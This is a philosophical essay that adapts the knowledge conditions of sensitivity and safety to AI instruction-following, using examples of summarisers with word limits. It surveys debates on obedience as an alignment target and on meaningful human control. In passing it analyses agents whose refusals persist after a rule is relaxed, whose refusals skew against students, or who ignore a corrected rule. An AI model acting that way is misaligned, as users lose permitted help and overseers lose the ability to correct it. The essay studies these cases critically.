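# Safety and sensitivity as standards for reliable instruction-following in AI

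## Instructions, compliance and luck

Instruction-following is the capacity of an AI system to do what a person tells it to do. Developers train language models for it, users depend on it, and several writers on AI safety hope that it will keep very capable systems under human control. It is hard to establish because a system can do what a user asked by accident. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, has long faced a similar problem, since people can believe something true by accident. Philosophers have proposed two conditions, called sensitivity and safety, to distinguish knowledge from accidentally true belief. Roughly, a system's compliance with an instruction is sensitive if its response would have changed with the instruction, and safe if the system could not easily have failed to comply.

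Suppose a user gives a news article to a summarising program and asks for a summary of at most 100 words. The program returns 82 words, but the limit had no effect on the length. The program writes about 80 words for every article, and would have done so if the user had asked for at most 50 words, or 300, or had set no limit.

The *instruction in force* is what someone entitled to direct the system has told it to do in a given situation, here the 100-word limit. The *response* is what the system does or writes in that situation. *Compliance* means that the response satisfies the instruction in force, for whatever reason, so the 82-word summary complies fully. *Lucky compliance* is in some way accidental, so it does not show that the system is reliable. The summariser is a *default complier*, meaning that it complies only because a fixed habit happens to match the instruction.

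One success cannot reveal the habit, since a program that did use the limit could have returned the same 82 words. A longer test may not reveal it either. Suppose a developer runs the program on 1,000 articles, always with a limit of 100 words, and it complies every time. A rival program adjusts its length to the limit but overshoots one time in four, so it scores 75 per cent. The fixed-length program scores higher, though only the rival responds to the limit. If the developer instead spreads the limits evenly over 50, 100, 150 and 200 words, the fixed-length program meets three limits out of four and the two programs tie at 75 per cent. Trying again may well help when the rival overshoots, but the fixed-length program will fail a 50-word request every time. Because the developer varied the limit, breaking the scores down by limit would reveal this difference.

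### Instruction-following as an alignment target

Reliable instruction-following matters much more in AI systems that act on their own than it does for the length of a summary, and some researchers want to base the safety of those systems on it. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, and an alignment target is the property developers try to instil to achieve this. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Seth Herd (2025) describes the target using a claim a developer might honestly make, that its first artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human breadth of ability, "will be safe because it will do what we tell it to." The main alternative is to train a system to have good values of its own.

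Herd expects developers to choose obedience for four reasons. It is the default when time is short, and it leaves the builders in control. It also brings some corrigibility, meaning that the system accepts correction, so the first attempt need not be perfect. Finally, people can instruct an obedient system to be honest and to help with alignment. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith grants that a system that pursues its own long-term goals with great force needs goals that are almost exactly right. But he argues that a system that follows instructions in safe ways mainly has to reject options for going rogue, and that quite strange or flawed motives could lead it to do so.

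The main worry is that an obedient AI will reproduce the faults of whoever gives it orders. Herd notes that instructions can be foolish, accidentally catastrophic or malicious, and that the danger grows as more people control such systems. The computer scientist Boaz Barak favours obedient AI but shares this worry. Barak's *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025) cites Edward Snowden, who leaked evidence of state surveillance, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer whose refusal, according to Barak, averted a nuclear launch. A government staffed by perfectly obedient machines would have no such employees. Barak would keep people in the loop for high-stakes decisions and have government AI put the constitution and the law ahead of other instructions.

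Barak, Carlsmith and Herd set different standards for whether a system is obedient, which is a separate question from whether obedience is desirable. Barak defines success as following the words and the intent of instructions "in all situations", but concedes that engineers will only ever approach this by degrees. Barak fears partial success more than total failure, because systems could behave well enough to be deployed and their damaging edge cases could be discovered too late. Carlsmith requires only safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs that the system actually meets, and draws a comparison with image classifiers, which are good enough for many real uses even though images designed to fool them still do. Herd thinks that even one failure in a thousand is intuitively far too many, though a system with built-in checks on itself might tolerate more.

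Requiring a system to follow instructions at a certain rate is different from requiring it to follow them across a range of situations. A system could carry out 999 of every 1,000 ordinary requests and still fail on a rare command to shut down. Herd also observes that developers train current models to predict text, follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems. A model trained this way may do what a user asked because the request happened to agree with one of its other aims. As long as the requests and those aims agree, its record looks the same as that of a model that would have followed the instructions even if they didn't.

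### Right by luck

Bertrand Russell described the best-known case of accidental success in *Human Knowledge* (1948). Someone forms a belief about the time by looking at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. The belief is true, but it is not knowledge. Griffin (2015) points out in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire* that Russell used the case only against the view that true belief is enough for knowledge, so he did not try to show that the person had good reasons. The philosopher Israel Scheffler argued that such reasons are easy to supply. The clock may have just come back from a repairer who swore that it was in perfect order.

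With that addition, the clock becomes an example of the problem that *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) made famous. The paper argues against the definition that a person knows a proposition exactly when it is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. Gettier assumed that people can be justified in believing something false, and that a person who validly deduces a conclusion from a justified belief is justified in believing the conclusion too. In Gettier's example, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job and, without knowing it, also has ten coins in his pocket. Smith's conclusion is true and justified, but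 it is true because of the coins in Smith's own pocket, while Smith's evidence is about the coins in Jones's.

One can easily build a Gettier case around the summariser. A trustworthy vendor tells a developer that the program adjusts its length to the limit. The developer concludes that it will keep to the next user's 100-word limit, and it does. The developer's belief about what the program will do is justified and true, but it was inferred from a false claim about how the program works.

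A looser analogy treats the program as the believer, its response as the belief, and satisfying the instruction as truth. The summariser is then like a stopped clock, with a constant output that is right when the circumstances suit it. The analogy is limited, because a stopped clock is wrong a few minutes later even if nobody touches it, while the summariser keeps complying for as long as users keep asking for 100 words. It is therefore less obvious in what sense the summariser's success is fragile.

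After Gettier, many philosophers looked for a condition on knowledge that would rule out beliefs that are true only by accident. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), one natural thought is that forming the belief must somehow depend on its truth. Robert Nozick's sensitivity condition and Ernest Sosa's safety condition both spell out that dependence using claims about what would have happened in other circumstances.

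### Possible worlds and the closest one

Such claims, like "If the limit had been 50 words, the summary would have had at most 50", are called counterfactuals. Philosophers usually explain what makes them true or false in terms of possible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* introduces the idea with a woman called Anne at her desk. Her situation is part of a larger one in the house, which is part of a larger one in the city, and so on up to the actual world, which includes everything. Things as a whole could have gone differently in countless ways, trivial or profound, and each complete way they could have gone is a possible world.

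David Lewis wrote A □→ C for "if A were true, C would be true". Call a world in which A is true an A-world. According to Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, A □→ C is true if some A-world where C holds is closer to the actual world than any A-world where C fails. In other words, it takes less of a departure from how things are to get A with C than to get A without C. (If A is impossible, the counterfactual is true by default.) Where there are A-worlds closer than all the rest, the rule is simpler:

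A □→ C is true exactly when C holds in all the closest A-worlds.

Let A be "the limit was 50 words" and C be "the summary had at most 50 words". In the closest A-worlds, the user has the same article and the same program but types 50 instead of 100. The program writes about 80 words, so A □→ C is false. Worlds in which the vendor had rewritten the program the week before are further off. They are also irrelevant because the comparison has to hold fixed this program's *method*, the process that leads from instruction to response.

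"Closer" means more similar overall. Lewis left this relation undefined, requiring only that any two worlds be comparable, with ties allowed, and that the actual world be closer to itself than any other world is. He accepted that the relation is vague, since counterfactuals are vague too. But judging closeness by plain resemblance gives some wrong answers. Kit Fine's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, is "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war." This seems true, yet a world where a short circuit stops the missiles looks far more like ours than a world in ruins. In 1979 Lewis replied by ranking the factors that make a world closer. Avoiding large violations of natural law matters most, then keeping as much of history as possible exactly the same, then avoiding even small violations. Rough likeness in later events counts for little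 or nothing. The short circuit adds a small violation and achieves only rough likeness, so the world with the war is closer. Critics have found cases that the ranking gets wrong, but it works well enough for the summariser. In the closest worlds, history is the same up to the request, the request is different, and the program runs from there.

Adding a detail to the "if" part of a true counterfactual can make it false, which matters for testing. A match would have lit if it had been struck, but not if it had been struck in a room without oxygen. Similarly, a better summariser might have kept to 50 words if the user had asked it to, but failed if the user had also pasted in a table of football results.

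The other concerns conditionals whose "if" part is already true. The actual world is then the closest A-world, so A □→ C is true whenever C is. So if a user did set a limit of 100 words and the program complied, however narrowly, "if the user were to set a limit of 100 words, the program would comply" is true. To detect that the program nearly failed, we have to consider all the *nearby situations* and not just the single closest world. Nearby situations, which philosophers call close possible worlds, are ways things could easily have been that are relevantly similar to how they are.

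For any situation *w*, let *I*(*w*) be the instruction in force and *R*(*w*) the system's response. Let @ be the actual situation. The system complies in *w* when *R*(*w*) satisfies *I*(*w*). A *contrary instruction* is one that the actual response, *R*(@), would not satisfy. "At most 50 words" is contrary for the 82-word summary, but "at most 150 words" is not.

Lewis also used counterfactuals to describe working instruments. A working barometer would have shown the matching reading for each pressure the air might have had, whereas one with a jammed needle can still be right at a single pressure. On this account, a person controls an outcome only if, across a fairly wide range of alternatives, the outcome depends on what the person does and what the person does depends on the outcome they want. A user who types a word limit is trying to control the length of a summary in this way. With the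 fixed-length program, what the user types varies with what the user wants, but the length does not vary with what the user types, so the user has no control over it even when the length is right. This is especially hard to notice with "at most" limits, because one short text satisfies many of them, while an instruction to write exactly 120 words would reveal the problem at once.

### Three questions about one response

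Whether the system complied is a question about the actual situation alone, and comparing *R*(@) with *I*(@) answers it: 82 words is within 100.

The summariser's compliance rate is measured over a set of requests, so it depends on the set as much as on the program. The summariser complies every time on one of the developer's test sets and three times in four on the other.

Whether the summariser would still have complied in slightly different circumstances depends on what changed. It would have failed if the limit had been 50 words, but it would almost certainly have succeeded if the limit had stayed at 100 and only the article, the hour or the wording of the request had changed, since its summaries stay near 80 words. The overshooting program is nearly the opposite. Its length follows the limit, but on a 100-word request it may stop at 97 words when it would have written 104 for a slightly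 different article.

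## Sensitivity: whether the response would have changed with the instruction

The fixed-length summariser would have written about 80 words whatever limit the user had set. Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which first appeared in the 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, includes a condition that detects the same fault in beliefs. Nozick's *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988), an abridged reprint, builds the theory from four conditions. A person S knows a proposition P when:

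1. P is true.
2. S believes P.
3. If P were false, S would not believe P. In symbols, ¬P □→ ¬B(P).
4. If P were true, S would believe P. In symbols, P □→ B(P).

Philosophers call condition 3 the variation condition and condition 4 the adherence condition. Nozick says that a true belief that meets both "tracks" the truth.

The variation condition explains why Smith lacks knowledge in Gettier's ten-coins case. If Smith had had only nine coins in his own pocket, his conclusion would have been false, but he would still have believed it. Nozick gives a similar case about who in an office owns a Ford.

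Nozick added adherence to handle the case of a person floating in a tank, whose operators produce beliefs by stimulating the brain. Suppose the operators make the person believe that they are in a tank. The belief is true, and the person would not hold it outside the tank, so variation holds. But the operators could just as easily have produced the opposite belief, so the person does not know that they are in a tank. Adherence also rules out knowledge in a case Nozick takes from Gilbert Harman, in which newspapers report a dictator's death and then falsely deny it. Everyone who encounters the denial believes it or becomes unsure, but one reader happens to miss it and still believes the truth.

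Under Lewis's rule for counterfactuals, adherence would follow from conditions 1 and 2. Nozick reads adherence more broadly. S must believe P in nearby worlds where P is true, out to some distance, whereas variation covers only the closest worlds where P is false.

### Holding the method fixed

Nozick found a problem with the simple version. A grandmother sees that her grandson is well when he visits. If he were ill or dead, her relatives would tell her that he was well, to spare her, and she would believe them. Variation fails, yet she plainly knows that he is well. As Baumann explains in *Nozick's defense of closure*, Nozick's answer was to tie the conditions to the method M that the person actually used:

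(¬P and S uses M to settle whether P) □→ S does not believe P by using M

(P and S uses M to settle whether P) □→ S believes P by using M

The grandmother's method is looking at him. If he were ill and she looked, she would see that he was ill, so her belief now passes. (Baumann thinks the most serious complaint against Nozick is a different one, about whether people know what they infer from things they know.)

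How well this works depends on how one describes the method. Barrington's *Where Tracking Loses Traction* treats the grandmother's case as one of preemption, where a backup cause would have produced the same effect if the actual cause had not. Barrington then changes the story so that the backup uses the same method. If the grandson were ill, he would be sitting with a book, and his grandmother would look at him and think he was absorbed in it. If the method is narrowed to watching him run around, then he must also run around in the imagined situation, even though he is ill, and she cannot tell that he is. Barrington concludes that if methods are narrow enough, no belief is ever sensitive.

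The same problem can arise with the summariser. If its method includes reading the words "at most 100", the limit can't change without changing the method. The method therefore has to include the program and its settings but not the content of the instruction.

### Machines that track human reasons

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied Nozick's conditions to machines that act for people, mainly weapons and cars. Campaigners and governments had agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over such machines, but nobody had a detailed theory of what the phrase meant.

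Their theory starts from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 account of moral responsibility. On that account, people are responsible for an action only if the mechanism that produced it is reasons-responsive. A mechanism is reasons-responsive if, given strong reasons to act differently, it would recognise them and act on them in a broad enough range of circumstances. For example, an agoraphobic who stays indoors while someone in the street needs rescuing recognises the reason to help, but the phobia makes it extremely hard to act on. The other circumstances matter only because they reveal a disposition that the actual mechanism already has, so Fischer and Ravizza do not require that the person could have brought them about.

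Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, and they use Nozick's conditionals to make reasons-responsiveness more exact. Suppose an officer relies on a system to find out whether there are children at a target. If there were no children, the system must not report any, and if there were, it must report them. It must also track the officer's moral reasons, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons changed. This is their tracking condition. (A separate condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for it.)

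Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury rises and falls with the temperature but should not move when only the humidity changes. They also describe a person who always accepts a new job only because the salary is higher. That person tracks money, even if every job happens to be rewarding in itself.

A machine can track the wrong thing. An image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies labelled new pictures correctly, but it was only detecting snow, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background and the husky pictures did not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give three conditions that the classifier would have to meet to track the animals themselves.

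The snow detector outputs "wolf" whenever someone shows it a wolf standing in snow, which explains its good results.

If someone showed the classifier an animal other than a wolf, it would have to label the animal "husky" or "non-wolf" across a great variety of possible worlds, with snow or with green vegetation. The classifier fails this condition because it would label a husky in the snow a wolf. The condition is stricter than Nozick's variation condition, which considers only the closest worlds where there is no wolf. If the only huskies in those worlds lived on grass, the classifier would label them correctly by accident, because it detects snow. Requiring a variety of backgrounds rules that out. The condition also requires the new answer to be correct, while Nozick's requires only that the old answer change. With two labels these requirements are equivalent, but a system that writes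 text could drop the old answer and still give a wrong one.

The condition corresponding to adherence is that the classifier would label a wolf "wolf" across a great variety of worlds. It fails this condition too, because it would label a wolf on grass "husky".

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow probabilistic systems to count as tracking, provided that people set a reasonable threshold of reliability for the purpose at hand.

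### Reasons close to the action and far from it

An autonomous system can respond to some of a person's reasons and ignore others. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, therefore propose ranking reasons by how closely they bear on the system's behaviour. Proximal reasons, such as a driver's reason to brake now, are close to the action. Distal reasons, such as the plan to get home safely, are broader and further from it. A car might brake, merge and give way well, yet drive in a way that fits a plan to get home quickly rather than safely.

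Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that the gap is wider for AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps with little supervision. In their example, an agent manages a research group leader's correspondence. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a good reason for that decision, such as a scheduling conflict or a peripheral topic. Over a week, however, most of the people it turns away are students, who tend to ask at short notice. The group leader is committed to mentoring and would reject this pattern, but no single refusal reveals it.

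As a remedy, Baum and colleagues propose that the leader write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the values it should weigh and when it should hand a decision back. They add that an agenda with no effect on the agent is only a statement of intent. The agent has to track the agenda, meaning that its behaviour must change when the agenda does.

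To test sensitivity to a standing instruction such as "keep time for my students", one would have to compare the whole week's calendar with the one the agent would have produced under "put journalists first". If the two calendars are the same, the agent was not following the standing instruction, however well it could defend each refusal.

### Sensitivity to an instruction

An instruction is narrower than a reason or an agenda, and usually easier to identify. The definitions below apply Nozick's variation condition to instructions instead of beliefs. Neither Nozick nor Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state them in this form. Let *r* be the actual response, *R*(@), and hold the system's method fixed.

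*Sensitivity*: in the closest situation with a contrary instruction, the system would not have given the same response.

*Strong sensitivity*: in that situation, the system would have complied with the contrary instruction.

Write Sat(*r*, *I*) for "*r* satisfies the instruction in force". The two conditions are then:

¬Sat(*r*, *I*) □→ *R* ≠ *r*

¬Sat(*r*, *I*) □→ Sat(*R*, *I*)

Here *I* and *R* stand for the instruction and the response in a given situation, while *r* always stands for the actual response. If several situations are equally close, the condition has to hold in all of them.

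Strong sensitivity implies sensitivity, because if the new response satisfies an instruction that *r* does not, it cannot be *r*. But a program can be sensitive without being strongly sensitive. For example, it might cut its summary from 82 words to 60 when the user asks for at most 50.

A language model rarely writes the same text twice, so "the same response" must mean the same in the respect the instruction is about. Here that is length, give or take the program's usual variation. If it meant the same words, the fixed-length program would count as sensitive, since under a 50-word limit it might return 79 words instead of 82. Strong sensitivity avoids this difficulty because anyone can count whether a summary has more than 50 words.

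Nozick had already tried to extend tracking from belief to action. The chapter on free will in Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations* raises the question of whether an action could be connected to something in the way that belief is connected to the truth when it is knowledge. Nozick's candidate was the action's "rightness" or "bestness". Harvard University's *Nozick's Philosophical Explanations* (2019), a course handout, reconstructs the idea and a difficulty with it. One might say that people track rightness if they would not do the act if it were not right, and would do it if it were. But suppose that giving to either of two charities is permissible. Someone who gives to one of them may well be tracking rightness, even though they could easily have given to the other. Reading "right" as "mandatory" does not help either. If giving to the first charity were merely permissible instead of mandatory,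 there would be nothing wrong with still giving to it. Nozick's solution was to use a different word in each conditional:

If the act were not permitted, the person would not do it.

If the act were mandatory, the person would do it.

Nozick eventually decided that this was not an account of free will, but it fits instructions well. "At most 100 words" permits many summaries and makes none of them mandatory. If "permitted" is replaced with "permitted by the instruction in force", the first conditional becomes sensitivity. This is also why a contrary instruction has to be one that the actual response fails to satisfy. If a user raises the limit from 100 words to 150, the program has no reason to change an 82-word summary. The second conditional instead tests whether the program would have returned a particular text if the user had dictated it.

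### Removing, reversing or adjusting the instruction

An evaluator testing a system's sensitivity has to choose what replaces the actual instruction, and the choice affects the result. For example, three programs might all comply with a limit of 100 words. A fixed-length program always writes 80. A two-setting program normally writes 150, but writes 80 if it finds the words "at most" and 300 if it finds "at least". An adjusting program writes 150 when there is no limit, and stays inside any limit it is given by a margin of ten per cent.

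| Instruction | Fixed-length | Two-setting | Adjusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 100 words | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| No limit | 80 | 150 | 150 |
| At least 200 words | 80 | 300 | 220 |
| At most 50 words | 80 | 80 | 45 |

Removing the limit shows whether the instruction made any difference. It does not test sensitivity as defined above, because without a limit there is nothing for an 80-word summary to violate. An unchanged response may also be fine. For example, a model that answers an English question in English will do so whether or not the user adds "answer in English". A changed response proves little, since the two-setting program's response changes too.

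Giving a system the opposite instruction tests its sensitivity to some degree, because an opposite is always contrary to the original. But the two-setting program passes this test, and even complies with the opposite instruction, although it never uses the number. Opposites can also be strange requests. A system asked to "summarise this inaccurately" might do it badly, or refuse, for reasons unrelated to how it handled "summarise this accurately".

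Changing the number from 100 to 50 exposes the two-setting program. It is also a smaller departure from what actually happened, so it will usually settle whether the program is sensitive. The evaluator must check that the new limit is contrary. For an 80-word summary, 79 and 50 are both contrary, and it is safer to treat such limits as about equally close and to try several of them, much as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require many backgrounds for the wolf. Although 79 is nearer to 100, the user could have typed 50 just as easily, and likeness of that kind counts for little in Lewis's ranking.

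### Systems that would have behaved well anyway

Suppose a company tells its customer-service agent never to give out customers' home addresses, and the agent never does. But suppose it would also have refused if told to give addresses to anyone who asked. The agent fails sensitivity, because the opposite instruction would not have changed what it did. Yet most people would surely prefer it to an agent that protects their address only because of an instruction that somebody could change.

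The agent's compliance is overdetermined, since either the instruction or the agent's own dispositions would have been enough to produce it. Epistemology has comparable cases. Barrington is as certain as anyone could be that Socrates was not thinking about the new PlayStation when he was handed the hemlock. This belief is not sensitive, because Barrington would still hold it in the absurdly remote worlds where Socrates was thinking about the PlayStation. Dacela (2019), in *Are Modal Conditions Necessary for Knowledge?*, argues that knowledge does not require sensitivity, partly by using cases where a belief rests on almost conclusive evidence but is insensitive.

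For instructions, the best reply is that sensitivity does not measure how good a system is. The agent's record is excellent evidence of how it will handle addresses but poor evidence that it follows instructions, so the company should not rely on that record when it forbids something new, such as quoting prices over the phone. The agent's fixed habit will also cause a problem if the company later decides to let customers have their own address read back to them to check a delivery, because the agent will still refuse.

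One could also try to defend the agent as Nozick defended the grandmother. Perhaps the instruction actually stopped it from giving out addresses, and its aversion would have done so only if the instruction had been missing. If we consider only the process that actually operated and leave out the backup, the agent's behaviour does depend on the instruction. But looking at a grandson and listening to relatives are obviously different methods, whereas a single neural network may produce both the obedience and the aversion, with no clear line between them.

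It may be easier to look for a step between the instruction and the refusal. Barrington notes that Lewis's theory of causation handles preemption with chains of dependence. Here the chain runs from the grandson's health to what his grandmother sees, and from there to what she believes. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* similarly applies the test to the reasons for a belief. On that view, a true belief is knowledge if it rests on reasons that would not obtain if the belief were false. For the agent, we would want to find an internal state that led to the refusal and would have been absent without the instruction, which we could not do from its outputs alone.

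The refusals might also depend on something other than the instruction. If the agent would give an address to an ambulance crew, it may be responding to the likely harm, which would bring it closer to tracking rightness in Nozick's sense. If it would refuse the crew too, it is just a default complier that happens to have a useful habit of withholding addresses.

### Instructions that should be refused

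Strong sensitivity faces a different objection, because an AI should refuse some contrary instructions. Suppose an agent backs up a hospital's patient records when an administrator asks it to. Under strong sensitivity, this counts as reliable only if the agent would have erased the records when asked, which is an alarming requirement.

In this case the definition is less demanding than it looks, because it concerns only the closest situations with a contrary instruction. In those, the administrator probably wants the backup tomorrow instead of tonight, or wants a different folder copied. An order to erase everything is much further away. Besides, an agent that makes the backup when told to, but refuses an order to erase the records, has changed its response, so it is sensitive in the ordinary sense even though it did not obey the order to erase.

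Prohibitions are a harder case. Any instruction contrary to keeping addresses private is an instruction to disclose them in some way. An agent that rightly refuses to disclose them acts just as it did under the prohibition, so it fails both conditions.

A natural reply is that only authorised instructions count. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the companies' public accounts of how their models should behave, both specify who can give these. The Model Spec's chain of command ranks OpenAI's rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'. The constitution gives different degrees of trust to Anthropic, the businesses that deploy Claude, and users. Under both documents, a command on a web page has no authority of its own, so an agent that reads "send me the customer list" on a website and does nothing has not disobeyed anyone.

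People with authority can give bad instructions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while it serves bad ends. They imagine a commander who knowingly carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. In their view, the weapon is tracking the commander's reasons, and the commander is to blame. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues instead that a system should track normative reasons, which actually count for or against an action, and not just motivating reasons, which move a person to act. On this view, a weapon that refused to take part in the attack might track reasons better than one that obeyed.

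Baum and colleagues also favour normative reasons, and connect them to people's roles. A person's role could limit their authority. A hospital administrator is entitled to decide when to back up the records, but presumably not to destroy the only copy. If so, an order to destroy it has no authority, and an agent that refuses is not disobeying a valid instruction.

This reply becomes empty if an instruction counts as in force only when the system ought to obey it. Strong sensitivity would then never require a system to do anything wrong, but nobody could apply the condition without first settling what the system ought to do. Anyone could also defend a system that refused reasonable requests by saying that the requests were not really in force. For the condition to be useful, the limits of authority need to be written down in advance, clearly enough that people can agree on whether an instruction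 falls within them. Both companies' documents contain some limits of this sort, which no developer or user can lift. Anthropic's constitution also lets Claude refuse a request from Anthropic itself if it is seriously unethical, which Claude has to judge for itself.

Written limits can change which situation counts as the closest one with a contrary instruction. If no user is entitled to order the disclosure of addresses, a user who types "read me her address" has not put a contrary instruction in force. The company would have to change its own rule, perhaps to let customers check where a parcel is going. Strong sensitivity would then require the agent to follow the new rule, though it could still refuse strangers. An agent that ignored the new rule would be strongly insensitive, which should worry its developers because they could no longer correct it.

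## Safety: whether the system could easily have failed to comply

A summariser can be sensitive to an instruction and still come close to breaking it. For example, the overshooting program stops at 97 words when the limit is 100. To detect this, we have to keep the limit fixed and ask how easily the program could have exceeded it.

Philosophers who defend a safety condition apply a similar standard to knowledge. They think a person knows something only if they could not easily have believed it falsely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* names Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard as the condition's foremost defenders. They disagree about which errors matter and how many are compatible with knowledge.

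### Sosa, Williamson and Pritchard

Sosa's version, from 1999, is a counterfactual:

B(P) □→ P

Safety requires that if S were to believe P, P would be true. Under Lewis's rule for such conditionals, every true belief would pass, so Sosa follows Nozick in rejecting the rule for cases where S already believes P. On Sosa's reading, P must be true in all close worlds where S believes P by the same method. Someone who looks at a stopped clock at noon and correctly believes it is noon fails this test, since they could easily have looked a minute earlier and formed the same belief when it was false. One close world where S falsely believes P by the same method makes the belief unsafe, but false beliefs about other things don't count.

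Close worlds where S has no belief about P don't count against safety either. In the encyclopedia's example, someone sees a car coming, though they could easily have turned to look at a squirrel and missed the car. Their belief that a car is coming is still safe.

Williamson holds that a person who knows something "could not easily have been wrong in a similar case". Like Sosa's condition, this tolerates no errors, but it covers more kinds of error. Suppose Pat draws cards from a hat and believes whatever is written on them. The first card reads that oranges are fruits, and the second that America is a province of Australia. Pat's belief about oranges is safe under Sosa's condition, because oranges are fruits in every close world, but not under Williamson's, because Pat could easily have formed a false belief by the same method. Some of Williamson's formulations also cover false beliefs in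 similar propositions that the person reaches by similar methods.

Williamson does not offer safety as a test for knowledge, because whether two cases are similar enough depends partly on whether we would say that the person knows. Nobody can therefore first establish that a belief is safe and then conclude that it is knowledge.

Pritchard starts with an account of luck. An event is lucky for someone if it matters to them and it happened, but it fails to happen in a wide class of nearby worlds with the same relevant starting conditions. I am luckier if a sniper's bullet misses me by a centimetre than if it misses by a metre, because the world in which it hits me is closer. Pritchard's condition for belief also depends on how close the worlds are. The belief must be true in all the very close worlds, and most of the nearby ones, where the person forms a belief about the matter in the same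 way.

Pritchard's version therefore tolerates a few errors, as long as they don't occur in very close situations. Suppose a summariser keeps to its limit except when the article contains a long table of figures. If the user could have chosen such an article, but not very easily, the summariser can still pass Pritchard's version. It fails Sosa's and Williamson's versions if that situation counts as close at all.

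### No risk or a small risk

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model that nearly always keeps to a limit still has some chance of breaking it. If everything with a non-zero chance could easily have happened, no such model ever complies safely. A natural reply is that "safe" just means "at low risk of failing".

Williamson rejects the reading of "safe" as "at small risk" because it breaks two inferences people ordinarily make about danger. If a bullet hit Ann, she was not safe from bullets. And if she was safe from X's bullets, from Y's and from everybody else's, she was safe from bullets. The first inference fails on this reading because unlikely things happen, and the second because small risks add up. Williamson concludes that to be safe is to be at no risk, in the sense that the bad outcome happens in no close world. A world can be distant because something in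 it goes against a trend, even if the trend is much weaker than a law of nature.

Small risks add up when an AI agent works through a long job. If an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking its instructions at each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing 1,000 steps without a failure is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. On the small-risk reading, the agent is safe at every step but unsafe over the whole job, whereas on the no-risk reading it could be safe in both respects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts the parallel consequence for knowledge, that on Williamson's view someone can know the conclusion of a very long deduction even though they were very likely to slip somewhere along the way. That may be right about knowledge, but a developer whose agent fails on most long jobs needs to know the failure rate, whether or not the agent counts as safe.

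### Three kinds of safety for instructions

Sosa, Williamson and Pritchard define safety for beliefs. The definitions below adapt safety to instructions by replacing the belief with the response, and truth with satisfying the instruction. None of the three states these definitions. Let *N* be the set of nearby situations, including the actual one, in which the system uses the same method, and let *r* again be the actual response.

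*Same-instruction safety*: in all nearby situations where this instruction is given, the system complies.

For every *w* in *N* with *I*(*w*) = *I*(@), *R*(*w*) satisfies *I*(*w*).

*Same-response safety*: in all nearby situations where the system gives this response, the response complies with the instruction in force there.

For every *w* in *N* with *R*(*w*) = *r*, *r* satisfies *I*(*w*).

*Global safety*: in all nearby situations, the system complies with whatever instruction is in force.

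For every *w* in *N*, *R*(*w*) satisfies *I*(*w*).

These definitions, like Sosa's and Williamson's, allow no failures. A version with Pritchard's tolerance would require compliance in all very close situations and in most nearby ones.

Suppose four programs have each written a summary within a 100-word limit, and the user could just as easily have set a limit of 50, 150 or 200. Summaries with the same number of words count here as the same response.

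| Program | Same-instruction | Same-response | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-length: always 80 words | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Overshooting: follows the limit, but sometimes exceeds it by a few words | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Half-adjusting: 60 words under a limit of 50, 80 under 100, 120 under 150 or 200 | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Adjusting: always ten per cent under the limit | Holds | Holds | Holds |

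The fixed-length program lacks same-response safety because its 80 words would have broken a limit of 50. The overshooting program has same-response safety because it writes 97 words only when the limit is 100, although it might exceed the limit on the next 100-word request. (If 104 words counted as the same response as 97, it would fail in the middle column too.) The half-adjusting program is safe for the actual limit and for the actual response, but it lacks global safety because it can break a 50-word limit.

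Same-instruction safety matters most to a user who is about to type a word limit, while same-response safety is more useful to someone who receives the finished summary without having seen the limit. For example, an editor who knows how the overshooting program works can tell from its length that a 97-word summary is within the limit.

Of the three, same-response safety is the closest to Sosa's safety condition, which requires that if a person held the belief, it would be true. Same-instruction safety corresponds loosely to Nozick's adherence condition, which requires that if the fact held, the person would believe it. Only one belief fits a given fact, but many summaries can satisfy the same limit, so same-instruction safety requires only that the system give some response that complies.

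Considering only cases where the same belief is held works better for knowledge than considering only cases with the same response does for instructions. The person who might have looked at the squirrel would then have had no belief about the car, and that possibility doesn't undermine the belief they actually have. But a program that crashes on half of all 100-word requests can still have same-response safety, because that standard considers only cases where the program produces the same response, such as an 80-word summary, and ignores the crashes. A user who asked for a summary and got nothing would not call the program reliable, so same-instruction safety is usually closer to what people want.

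All three conditions depend on which instructions are nearby. If an office form always fills in "100 words" and nobody could easily change it, no nearby situation has a lower limit. The fixed-length program then passes all three, even though it ignores the form.

### Responses that could not have been wrong

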